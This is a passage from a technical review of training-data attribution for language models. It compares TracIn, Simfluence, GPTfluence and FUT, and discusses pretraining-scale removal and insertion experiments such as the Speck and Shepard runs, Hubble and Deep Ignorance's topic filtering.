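TracIn's standard dot product also assumes SGD, so it omits AdamW's running averages and scaling. Garima and colleagues note that the formula should change for other optimisers. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng and colleagues found that the mismatch between SGD and AdamW accounts for a larger share of the error at low learning rates and near the end of training. Leaving out the later steps does least harm in those conditions, but the mismatch may still make TracIn inaccurate. On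 GPT-2, their SGD formula was much less accurate than the version matched to AdamW, even though it accounts for the later steps. TracIn leaves those steps out, so there is little reason to expect it to be more accurate than their SGD formula.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, report a similar problem for credits. When training used Adam, a close relative of AdamW, SGD-based scores had a correlation of only about 0.11 with the true in-run contributions. This comparison involves no removal, so it shows that the usual formula can fail at its own task of dividing up the loss changes. The 2024 version of *Data Shapley in One Training Run* had described SGD as an effective stand-in for Adam, based on its experiments. Both findings can be true, since scores may be good enough to pick out bad text in bulk and still be poor estimates for single examples.

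Quirke and colleagues recommend that users who want to estimate the effect of removing an example use the method closest to full unrolled differentiation that they can feasibly run. Credits are better suited to choosing data during training, where Deng and colleagues found that looking only a short way ahead can be enough.

### Credit as a question of its own

Garima and colleagues want TracIn to explain how the query's loss fell between the start and end of training, and they don't think it should be judged by the effect of removing an example. They argue that removal is the worse question to ask when the data contain copies, because deleting one copy doesn't reveal the copies' combined effect.

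The toy model partly supports this argument. If training uses only two copies of C, the parameter goes 0 → 1 → 1.5. Skipping either copy raises the final loss on a query of value 2 by 0.375, but skipping both raises it by 1.875. The separate removal effects add up to only 0.75, less than half of the joint effect. The credits, 1.5 and 0.375, add up to the full 1.875.

This makes credit attractive for dividing a fixed sum, such as a payment to the people who supplied the data. A developer who wants to know whether the model would have done as well without an example still needs to know the effect of removing it, even if the credits describe the run accurately.

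Basing payment on credit has its own problem, because credit depends on the order of training. The two copies of C are identical, but the first gets four times as much credit as the second because training used it first. In a large run, texts from the first few steps can also get credit for teaching basic grammar that almost any other text would have taught. Averaging over both orders would give each copy of C about 0.94, which seems fairer. But averaging for a real network would take many training runs, and the result would describe the training procedure rather than the deployed model.

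## Simulating training runs on altered data

Averaging an example's credit over many orders takes many training runs, and so does measuring the effects of many removals. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) proposes learning to predict new runs from records of old ones. Its simulator takes an ordered list of training batches and the query's loss before training, and predicts the query's loss after every step. To estimate the effect of removing an example, the user deletes it from the list and simulates again. The user can also move, replace or repeat an example.

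The simulator needs no gradients or parameters. It learns only from which examples each recorded step used and the query's loss before and after that step.

### Two factors for each example

With one example per batch, the update rule is

Lₜ = α Lₜ₋₁ + β

where Lₜ is the query's loss after step t, and α and β are two numbers that belong to the example used at that step. The example multiplies the previous loss by α and then adds β.

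Suppose example P has α = 0.5 and β = 0, example Q has α = 0.8 and β = 0.3, and the query's loss starts at 2.

| Order | Loss with P | Loss without P | Effect of removing P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 2 → 1 → 1.1 | 2 → 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Q, P | 2 → 1.9 → 0.95 | 2 → 1.9 | 0.95 |

P halves the loss each time it is used, so three uses in a row would lower a loss of 2 by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. Q moves the loss a fifth of the way towards 1.5, so it lowers a loss above 1.5 and raises one below it.

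A single additive score can't represent any of this. It corresponds to setting α to 1 for every example, so each use of an example changes the loss by the same amount regardless of what came before, and the order of training makes no difference. Guu and colleagues show that TracIn and influence functions are both additive in this sense.

Order affects the final loss only if the examples have both kinds of factor. In an illustration from Guu and colleagues, two training examples each halve a loss of 100, so the final loss is 25 in either order. The order still changes how much credit each example gets, because the first lowers the loss by 50 and the second by 25.

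The rule also gives a simple formula for removal. Skipping an example at step t leaves the loss at Lₜ₋₁ instead of Lₜ, and every later step multiplies this difference by its own α:

predicted effect = (Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ) × αₜ₊₁ × … × α_T

The part in brackets is the example's ideal TracIn credit. The later factors replace the matrices in unrolled differentiation with one number per step. For the order P, Q, the formula gives 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, as in the table.

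For larger batches, the simulator sums the α values and the β values of the examples in the batch. Simply deleting an example from a batch can therefore distort the prediction. If a batch of four has no effect on the loss, its α values add up to 1, so each is about 0.25. Without one of them the sum is 0.75, and the rule predicts that the loss falls by a quarter, even though the missing example did nothing. The user has to replace the example or move later ones forward, which are different kinds of removal.

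### Fitting the factors

With one example per batch, finding an example's factors means fitting a straight line to its recorded uses. Each use gives one point, with the loss before the step on the horizontal axis and the loss after it on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is α and its vertical intercept is β. In the two runs above, Q took the loss from 1 to 1.1 and from 2 to 1.9, so α is 0.8 and β is 0.3.

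Each example must be used at least twice, at different losses, to estimate its two factors. With larger batches, a single regression estimates the factors for all n training examples together, so it has 2n unknowns and needs at least 2n recorded steps. Real losses are noisy, and Guu and colleagues used far more data than the minimum. Their 20 fitting runs used each example about 51 times on average in two small tasks and 20 times in a larger one. Measuring the loss only at every tenth step requires ten times as much training to collect the same number of points.

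Every query needs its own 2n factors, but the same runs can be used for all queries. Guu and colleagues note that developers often train a model several times anyway, so collecting the records may take little extra work. They make an exception for pretraining large language models, where a single run can take months.

If an example never appeared in the recorded runs, the regression has no data for fitting that example's factors. The regression includes a penalty that pulls all factors towards zero, so it would set both α and β to zero for the new example. With one example per batch, the simulator would then predict that the query's loss drops to zero as soon as training uses that example.

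### How well Simfluence predicted new runs

Guu and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuning. Their main model was T0, a language model with three billion parameters. The two small tasks were COPA, in which the model picks the most plausible of several next sentences, and RTE, in which it decides whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they made 32 runs. Each run trained on a random 64 of the same 100 examples for four epochs, in batches of four, with a new shuffle every epoch. They fitted the factors on 20 runs, used 2 to set the size of the penalty, and predicted the other 10.

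The table gives results for fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model. The error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual loss over all steps and queries. The correlation is the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses.

| Method | COPA error | COPA correlation | RTE error | RTE correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracInCP, 10 checkpoints | 5.87 | 0.45 | 3.32 | 0.04 |
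| Additive factors only | 2.51 | 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.54 |
| Multiplicative factors only | 1.56 | 0.76 | 5.82 | 0.60 |
| Both factors | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

TracInCP did worst on three of the four measures, even though Guu and colleagues rescaled its predictions to fit the true losses as closely as possible. The additive version uses actual loss changes instead of TracInCP's dot products of gradients, so most of the gap between the two methods comes from the dot products.

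The correlation was lower when fine-tuning changed the whole model. It was 0.63 on COPA and 0.81 on RTE for T0, and between 0.38 and 0.57 for a version of T5, an older language model. The lowest correlation came from the largest task, Winogrande, in which the model works out what a pronoun refers to. Each Winogrande run used 1,024 of 1,536 examples. The error showed no clear trend. For T0, it fell from 1.50 to 0.27 on COPA but rose from 0.82 to 6.71 on RTE.

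These correlations rank queries by their final loss within one training run, whereas the LDS ranks altered datasets for one query. Some queries are harder than others in every run, so a simulator that had learned each query's usual final loss, and nothing about individual training examples, could get a high correlation. Neither Guu and colleagues nor their successors compare their simulators with such a baseline.

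### Predicting the factors from text

Guu and colleagues suggested computing the factors from the examples' content, which would let a simulator handle new examples. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a simulator, GPTfluence, in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*. A small pretrained language model, which stays fixed, turns the text of each training example and each query into a list of numbers. GPTfluence multiplies each list by its own learned matrix and takes the dot product of the results to get α. A second pair of matrices gives β. The simulator can therefore handle any pair of training example and query, including pairs absent from the recorded runs.

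Chai and colleagues recorded 352 runs of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The data came from five tasks: RTE, judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions, turning structured data into sentences (WebNLG), and translating between German and English. In the fine-tuning experiments, each run trained on 128 of 200 examples from one task, and the simulator learned from 25 runs per task and predicted 5 others. In the instruction-tuning experiments, each run mixed examples from several tasks and added written instructions. The table shows the instruction-tuning results, averaged over the five tasks, with error first and correlation second.

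| Method | 410M model | 1B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, final model | 6.48, 0.42 | 9.37, 0.45 | 2.67, 0.39 |
| TracInCP, every step | 0.41, 0.42 | 0.84, 0.45 | 2.34, 0.71 |
| Simfluence | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.93, 0.88 |
| GPTfluence | 0.09, 0.86 | 0.06, 0.90 | 0.07, 0.98 |

GPTfluence had by far the lowest error at every size. Its lead was smaller in fine-tuning, where its average error was 0.015 against Simfluence's 0.026 and their correlations were almost the same (0.933 and 0.931). It can also predict other measurements, such as BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference. Measuring the loss only once every ten steps cut the time for collecting records by almost 90%, and GPTfluence still ranked queries better than Simfluence did with full records.

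Some of the high correlations are easy to get. On translation with the 410-million-parameter model, even the gradient dot product reached 0.96, although it averaged only 0.42 over the five tasks. That model trained for 288 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.0000002, so AdamW could move each parameter by only about 0.00003. If the losses barely changed, their order at the start would largely determine their order at the end.

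Chai and colleagues also tested GPTfluence on training examples and queries that were missing from its records. The table gives the results for fine-tuning.

| New to the simulator | RTE error | RTE correlation | WebNLG error | WebNLG correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.011 | 0.99 |
| Training examples | 0.346 | 0.91 | 1.251 | 0.89 |
| Queries | 0.351 | −0.02 | 0.403 | 0.12 |
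| Both | 0.984 | −0.05 | 0.886 | 0.19 |

They conclude that GPTfluence generalises to unseen data, and better to new training examples than to new queries, but the figures support a weaker claim. With new training examples, the correlation stayed high, but the error was about ten times larger on RTE and more than a hundred times larger on WebNLG. With new queries, the correlation almost disappeared, even though the simulator starts from each query's true initial loss. This is roughly what we would expect if GPTfluence had mostly learned how each query's loss tends to develop, and much less about how particular training texts affect it. In instruction tuning, the correlation was low even when only the training examples were new (−0.08 on RTE and 0.36 on WebNLG).

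A test on wrong labels supports the same conclusion. Chai and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a sentiment dataset and ranked each example by its α, with the example itself as the query. Checking examples in this order uncovered the flipped labels about as fast as checking them in random order, and slightly more slowly than using TracInCP's order. However, correcting labels in this order improved the retrained classifier more than correcting them in TracInCP's order, which is hard to explain if it uncovered fewer of the errors.

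### Simulators since GPTfluence

Learned simulators seem to have advanced little since 2024. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists GPTfluence under "other techniques", outside its three main families of attribution methods. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* calls methods that follow the training trajectory the research frontier. Its examples, including TracIn and SOURCE, all rely on gradients.

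The closest recent work predicts the effect of reordering without learning from many runs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, considered training a neural network to map an order of batches to a final set of parameters. They rejected the idea because there would be too few recorded runs to learn from. (Predicting every parameter is much harder than predicting one loss, so the objection applies less strongly to Simfluence.)

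Their method, FUT, starts from one recorded training run. For each step t of a new order, it takes the update that the recorded model at step t would have made on the new batch, then corrects it for the difference between the recorded parameters and the simulated ones. The correction is a first-order estimate, or optionally a second-order one. FUT computes the updates in advance for every combination of recorded step and batch, so a run of T steps needs T² of them. Yang and colleagues compare this with retraining on every possible order, which would be far slower but which nobody would do in practice. For a run as long as Speck and Shepard's, with 9,536 steps, FUT would need about 91 million batch gradients, as many as 9,536 ordinary training runs. FUT also reorders whole batches and doesn't remove single examples.

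*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether large language models can forecast training runs. In one worked example, the task is to predict the loss of a one-layer model from the early part of the run, the architecture, the optimiser and the training budget. The example lists the make-up of the training data among the unknowns. Such forecasts could help plan a run, but they can't show what would happen without a particular training example.

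### When the loss is not enough

Simfluence would reproduce the toy run exactly if the measurement were the parameter θ. Each step halves θ and adds half the example's value, so every example has α = 0.5, and β is 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Dropping A from the list then correctly gives 0 → 0 → 1.

The rule fails when the measurement is the loss. For a query of value 1, the step on A leaves the loss at 0.5, so a simulator that tracks only the loss must predict that skipping A would not change the loss at any later step. In the real run, the losses with and without A differ by 0.5 after the step on B. Better fitting can't fix this, because two different models have the same loss and the next example affects them differently.

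Tracking more than one loss can help. In the toy model, the losses on queries of value 0 and 2 together determine θ. A network has far more parameters, and nobody has shown how many losses would be enough. GPTfluence can use several previous losses of the same query instead of only the last. On RTE, using ten raised the correlation from 0.75 to 0.79 and left the error unchanged. On WebNLG, it didn't help.

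Fixed factors also prevent an example's effect from changing sign after its own step, unless some later α is negative. So under the removal formula, an example that lowered the loss at its own step must have helped the final model. In the toy run with a query of value 1.2, however, A lowers the loss at its own step but leaves the final model worse. Lee and colleagues found a related problem in their small linear network, where "dog" first helped the network learn "sparrow" and later interfered. A single pair of factors would average over the two periods.

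The timing of a step matters too. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) measured how well a finished language model remembers each batch of its training data. They report that this depends on the step at which the model trained on the batch, and that it can be predicted from the optimiser's settings before training starts. The two-factor rule treats early and late uses alike, and Guu and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the learning rate and the optimiser's state. A simulator could take the step and the learning rate as inputs.

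The rule doesn't distinguish copies from unrelated examples either. If two examples each halve the loss, the second always lowers it by less than the first, whether it repeats the same fact or teaches a different one. The rule also can't give two examples a joint effect that neither has alone. Guu and colleagues imagine one text that says Paris is in France and another that says France is in Europe. A model might need both to learn that Paris is in Europe.

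### Trusting a simulated removal

A simulator can predict only runs like those it was fitted to. All of Guu and colleagues' runs for a given task and model started from the same pretrained checkpoint and used batches of four, and none lasted more than 384 steps. The fitted factors therefore can't be used to predict the effect of removing the same text from pretraining, or the results of a run with a different learning rate.

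Within those limits, the published tests don't show how accurate a simulated removal is. Both papers test predictions for runs on new random subsets in new orders, but neither compares a simulated removal of one example with an actual one. Guu and colleagues describe leave-one-out as a special case of their task, but cite an argument against making it the main target, because removing one example usually changes the loss too little.

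The errors in the table for T0 correspond to typical mistakes of about 1.2 in the loss on COPA and 0.9 on RTE, probably much more than the effect of one example. The simulator could still estimate that effect well, because errors that are equal in the simulations with and without the example cancel in the difference. But it could also predict both runs fairly well and get the small difference between them wrong. A direct test would be to replay a recorded run without one example and compare the actual change with the simulated one. Each run has fewer than 400 steps, so this would take little compute compared with the runs already made for fitting.

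## Removal experiments at pretraining scale

When a run lasts a few hundred steps, an experimenter can test the predicted effect of removing an example by training again without it. Pretraining takes much longer. In the GPT-2 experiments of Speck and Shepard, one run takes 9.8 hours on one machine and uses about 2.4 million rows of text (9,536 × 256). Retraining without each row in turn would take about 2,700 years on that machine, and the results would cover only one seed of a model with 124 million parameters.

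| Removal | Time on one machine |
|---|---|
| One row, one seed, with and without the row | 20 hours |
| One row, eight seeds, with and without the row | 6.5 days |
| Every row, one seed | 2,700 years |
| Every row, one seed, each rerun starting at the row's own step | 1,400 years |
| Every row in the last 500 steps, one seed, each rerun starting at the row's own step | 3.8 years |

Starting each rerun at the step that used the removed row halves the time on average, but it requires a checkpoint for every step. With AdamW, a checkpoint holds three numbers for each parameter, so each checkpoint of this model takes about 1.5 gigabytes and the whole run takes about 14 terabytes. Saving every fiftieth step, as Speck and Shepard did, cuts the total to about 280 gigabytes and adds at most 49 steps to each rerun.

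The total rises steeply with scale because the compute for one run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and the number of rows to remove also grows with the number of tokens. A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens needs about 12,000 times as much compute per run as this GPT-2 and has 220 times as many rows. Removing each row once would take about seven billion years on the same machine.

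Removal experiments don't need to cover every row, and measuring the effect of removing one chosen row is feasible for a small model. But if the row's average effect is small compared with the noise between seeds, measuring it can take thousands of training runs.

### Records and exact repetition

Replaying a training run also requires the batch order, a saved checkpoint and the optimiser's state, which many developers don't publish. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used OLMo, a family of open language models, in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* because OLMo's developers had released all of these.

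The computation must also be deterministic. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding, and training can amplify these small differences. Speck and Shepard compared a hash, a short fingerprint of the parameters, across runs with the same seed and confirmed that the runs matched. Stopping and resuming partway could have introduced other differences, but none of the runs did so.

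### One passage, used once

Speck and Shepard made 32 runs, four for each of the eight seeds. One run in each group of four, the twin, used the original data. In the other three, they replaced one row at step 200, when the learning rate reaches its peak. The new rows had the same surrounding text but different 194-token passages:

- a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for the Beatles' drummer on part of their 1964 tour;
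- an invented account of a Beatles session pianist called Gizmo Harrington;
- a string of random keyboard characters.

The two accounts were matched so that each changed the batch's gradient by about 2.2% of its length, with a difference of only 0.14% between them. This makes it hard to attribute any difference in their effects to one account having a larger gradient.

The table shows the advantage on each passage, which is how much lower the loss was for models trained on that passage than for models trained on the other account. Loss is measured in nats (natural-logarithm units), so an advantage of 0.04 nats means that the model gives each token about 4% more probability on average. The last column shows the smallest final advantage that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting.

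| Passage | After 50 steps | At the end | p-value at the end | Smallest detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmo Harrington | 0.039 | 0.0095 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Jimmie Nicol | 0.044 | −0.0093 | 0.71 | 0.079 |

Speck and Shepard conclude that the model learned each passage from one use and then lost it. The evidence for the loss is stronger for Harrington than for Nicol. If the Harrington advantage had stayed at 0.039, the experiment would very probably have detected it. The final Nicol scores were so noisy that the experiment would have missed an advantage that stayed at 0.044 more often than not, so this result is weak evidence about whether the model forgot the passage.

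When Speck and Shepard compared altered runs with their unaltered counterparts rather than with each other, the largest final difference was 0.052 nats, on a passage the altered runs had never seen. They attribute this difference to drift shared by all the runs with a replaced row. Without that passage as a control, an experimenter could easily mistake this drift for an effect of content.

### How far one row moved the model

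As the advantage on the passage faded, the altered models moved further from their twins. For the Harrington runs, the average straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters was 1.4 after 50 steps, 8.7 after 100, 220 around the middle of training and 237 at the end. Across all three kinds of passage, the final distance averaged 235, which is 44% of the distance between twins with different seeds.

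The distance barely depended on what the row contained. Random characters moved the parameters as far as either account did, to within 2% at every checkpoint. Parameter distance is therefore a poor measure of influence. It shows that the run was disturbed, but almost any other replacement text might have moved the parameters just as far.

Speck and Shepard also measured the loss barrier, which indicates whether two models lie in the same valley of the loss surface. They mixed the two models' parameters in 21 evenly spaced proportions, from all of one model to all of the other, and measured each mixture's loss on held-out text. The barrier is the most that the loss rises above a straight line between the two models' own losses. It averaged 0.148 nats between an altered model and its twin, and 4.93 between twins with different seeds. The first barrier is only 3% of the second, so replacing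 the row seems to have moved the model within its valley rather than into another.

The gap between 44% and 3% is large, but neither percentage is exact. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, which inflates the distance between seeds and makes 44% an underestimate. The barrier between seeds is limited because loss can't rise much beyond that of random guessing. The mixtures of two seeds reached about 8.1 nats, and guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give 10.8.

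Before training the models, Speck and Shepard registered one main test, a comparison of the barriers produced by the true and invented accounts. The barriers differed by 0.0068, well below the 0.032 that the experiment could reliably detect. The main evidence on learning and forgetting comes from the passage scores, which they added later as an exploratory measure.

This is one of the most direct measurements of a single example's effect in pretraining, but it comes from a preprint that tests only one pair of accounts at one step in one small model. The test also replaces a row instead of removing it, so it doesn't show the effect of leaving the row out.

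### Changes in the first steps

Removing a row even earlier might have had a much larger effect. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, slightly changed the parameters of one copy, and trained both copies on the same batches with all other randomness fixed. Their main experiments used ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

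Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single parameter at the start of training was enough to leave a loss barrier between the two finished networks. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through the run. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial parameters, produced any barrier. Wider and shallower networks, larger batches and a slower rise in the learning rate all made training more stable. Even the most stable combination they tried left a barrier when they changed the network at the start.

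The experiments changed the model's parameters rather than its training data. In one version, the change was a rescaled gradient from an extra batch. This is close to replacing data, since the new data also change the parameters through a gradient.

Speck and Shepard made their replacement about 2% of the way through training, after ResNet-20's most sensitive period, so their small barrier fits this pattern. The 0.5% figure may not apply to language models. If it did, the sensitive period in their run would cover the first 48 steps, or about 12,000 rows. Removing any one of those rows could send the model to a different valley, more because the run changed at all than because of the row's content.

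Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are generally far less sensitive to small changes than randomly initialised ones. But when they fine-tuned the language models BERT and OLMo, checkpoints with more pretraining were sometimes more sensitive than those with less. An experimenter who reruns only fine-tuning therefore still needs to check how much the result varies.

### Facts inserted into a running model

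Adding a text and removing it are the same comparison in opposite directions, if everything else stays equal. Researchers often prefer to add text because they can write something the model has never seen and choose when the model trains on it.

Chang and colleagues resumed training one- and seven-billion-parameter OLMo models from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They replaced part of some batches with passages about fictional people, places and events. Each passage appeared once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words, with 100 steps between uses. Training then continued on the normal data. At every step, the researchers measured the log-probability of a key phrase in three kinds of test sentence: one copied from the passage, one paraphrased, and one that required combining several of the passage's statements.

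The log-probability rose after each use, peaked a few steps later because AdamW spreads a gradient's effect over several steps, and then fell. The share of the gain that remained declined almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so about as much disappeared between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The gain was largest for copied sentences, but it faded more slowly for sentences that combined statements. Repeating the same wording produced larger gains than paraphrasing, but those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the log-probability was similar under both methods.

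Chang and colleagues infer that a model learns a fact by accumulating small gains, each of which starts to fade before the next one arrives. If the fact appears too rarely, the model may lose each gain completely and never learn the fact. They extrapolated the threshold for "too rarely" from fitted lines. Still, their account explains why removing one occurrence can have almost no effect on the finished model, even though removing all of them would eliminate the knowledge.

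These experiments have no matching run without the insertions. Instead, the researchers compared the model's predictions before and after it trained on each insertion. This makes sense for invented facts, since nothing else in the data should teach them. It wouldn't work for a real fact, because the model might be learning it from other texts in the same period.

### Text inserted early or late

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models through complete pretraining runs. The models had one or eight billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on nearly the same text in nearly the same order, with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions added. The researchers inserted each addition at a random position between two documents, then trimmed the training sequence back to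 its normal length.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues ran many experiments in one training run by randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Texts that appear zero times serve as controls, so estimating the average effect of a given number of copies doesn't require a new run for each text. The comparison only works if the texts barely affect one another. To check this, the researchers trained three smaller models, each with one category of added text, and the results matched those of the model with all the categories.

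A test of timing used six more one-billion-parameter models, each with insertions in only one half or one quarter of training. When all the insertions came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no sign of having memorised them. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model whose insertions were spread over the whole run. Some of this increase could come from the copies being closer together, although the first-quarter model forgot copies that were just as close together.

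The first-quarter result extends Speck and Shepard's finding from one use to as many as 256, in a larger model. But a single use can still have an effect at the end of training. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question measurably raised accuracy on three of the inserted test sets. These copies fell at random points throughout the run, some near the end. The result is also an average over many questions, which makes small effects easier to detect than in an experiment on one passage.

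Memorisation is a narrow measure, because a text may affect a model in ways that don't show up when the model predicts that text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues describe their tests as a lower bound on what a model has memorised. An early text could also have helped the model learn something general that it kept after losing the wording, and none of these insertion experiments rules that out.

### Removing a whole topic

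A developer who can afford only a few pretraining runs can retrain from scratch without a large group of documents each time, treating the group as the unit of removal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether filtering the training data would keep a model from learning about biology relevant to weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed a mid-training stage with more specialised text.

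The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. The other filter did the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it used a second classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. It removed 4.96% of the mid-training documents and replaced them with other flagged but harmless documents, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

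O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for slightly more than one epoch to keep the number of training tokens equal. The filtered models therefore saw some of the remaining text twice, and the comparison measures the effect of replacing text on one topic with repeated text on others.

The filtered models performed at chance on a test of the target knowledge in which the model scores each possible answer separately. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions. They showed no clear loss of general ability. The multiple-choice result is harder to interpret because a model can guess some answers without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on the original question set, so the researchers dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone.

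Filtering by topic gives much stronger evidence about what training data do than any single-document experiment could at this scale. It also removes most copies and paraphrases. But the total effect can't be divided among the documents. Removing any one of them might have changed nothing, since the others covered the same material, and some were probably irrelevant, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little.

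### Small models in place of large ones

Another way to save compute is to change the data for a small model and assume that a large one would respond similarly. Examples can actually be removed this way, but from the small model's training data rather than the large one's. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested the assumption with language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters. They trained models of each size on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four produced by data-selection methods. For each of six test sets, they checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for the largest one.

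Results from the small models generally agreed closely with those from the largest, even at 57 million parameters and 1/175 of the compute. On some tests, the small models' results predicted which datasets would suit the large model even when the small models did no better than guessing. Results from the smallest models, trained with 1/370 of the compute, were less reliable on the factual questions in SQuAD and TriviaQA.

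These datasets differ from one another far more than two datasets that differ by one document. Khaddaj and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of individual examples, using image classifiers. They computed attribution scores from small networks with TRAK, a variant of influence functions, and used them to predict how the largest network would behave after retraining on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, replacing the largest network's own scores with those of a network 1,000 times smaller lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19. The smaller network's scores were therefore almost as useful as the largest network's, but neither set predicted the outcomes well. A better attribution method might reveal larger differences between model sizes.

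The effect of a single example may not transfer between model sizes. Chang and colleagues found that a passage raised the log-probability of its facts more in the seven-billion-parameter model than in the one-billion-parameter one. Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that larger models memorise texts from fewer copies, but that a model memorises a text less well when the same number of copies is spread through a larger corpus. Khaddaj and colleagues gave their small models both fewer parameters and less data, so these two effects would push a small model's result in opposite directions, and there's no reason to expect them to cancel.

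A small model also can't reproduce the order-dependent effects of the large model's own run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found that rankings of individual blocks of text barely agreed even between two seeds of the same model. A small model can therefore, at best, estimate how the data affect large models on average.

### Continuing from a late checkpoint

The last option keeps the same model but shortens the rerun by starting from a checkpoint. If training used the example after the checkpoint, the experimenter can replay the remaining steps without it, which is exactly trajectory-specific leave-one-out for that occurrence. If training used the example before the checkpoint, its effect is already in the parameters, and the experimenter can use further training only to measure the model's current sensitivity to it.

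The saving is large for late examples. Removing a row at step 9,000 of Speck and Shepard's run would take 536 steps, or about 33 minutes. The method also works for groups of examples. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues used it to delete whole families of arithmetic text from training that continued from a checkpoint.

However, the results of late removals can't substitute for those of early ones. In the Hubble models, tests detected a clear trace of text from the last quarter of training but none of text from the first quarter. A late example has fewer steps to fade over, and the learning rate is usually lower by then. Chang and colleagues found that repeated passages faded more slowly when training resumed from the latest checkpoint, but the difference disappeared when they used the same constant learning rate for every checkpoint.

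In the same experiments, the gain just after the model saw a passage was about the same at all three stages of pretraining, whether or not the learning rates were equal. A late checkpoint might therefore be good enough for estimating how much a model immediately learns from a text, but it can't show how much the model would have retained if it had seen the text earlier.

The choice of checkpoint can matter a great deal when the model is learning a new skill. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either, and then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. Removing part of the arithmetic data could affect the two models quite differently, so a result from one checkpoint may not hold for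 another.
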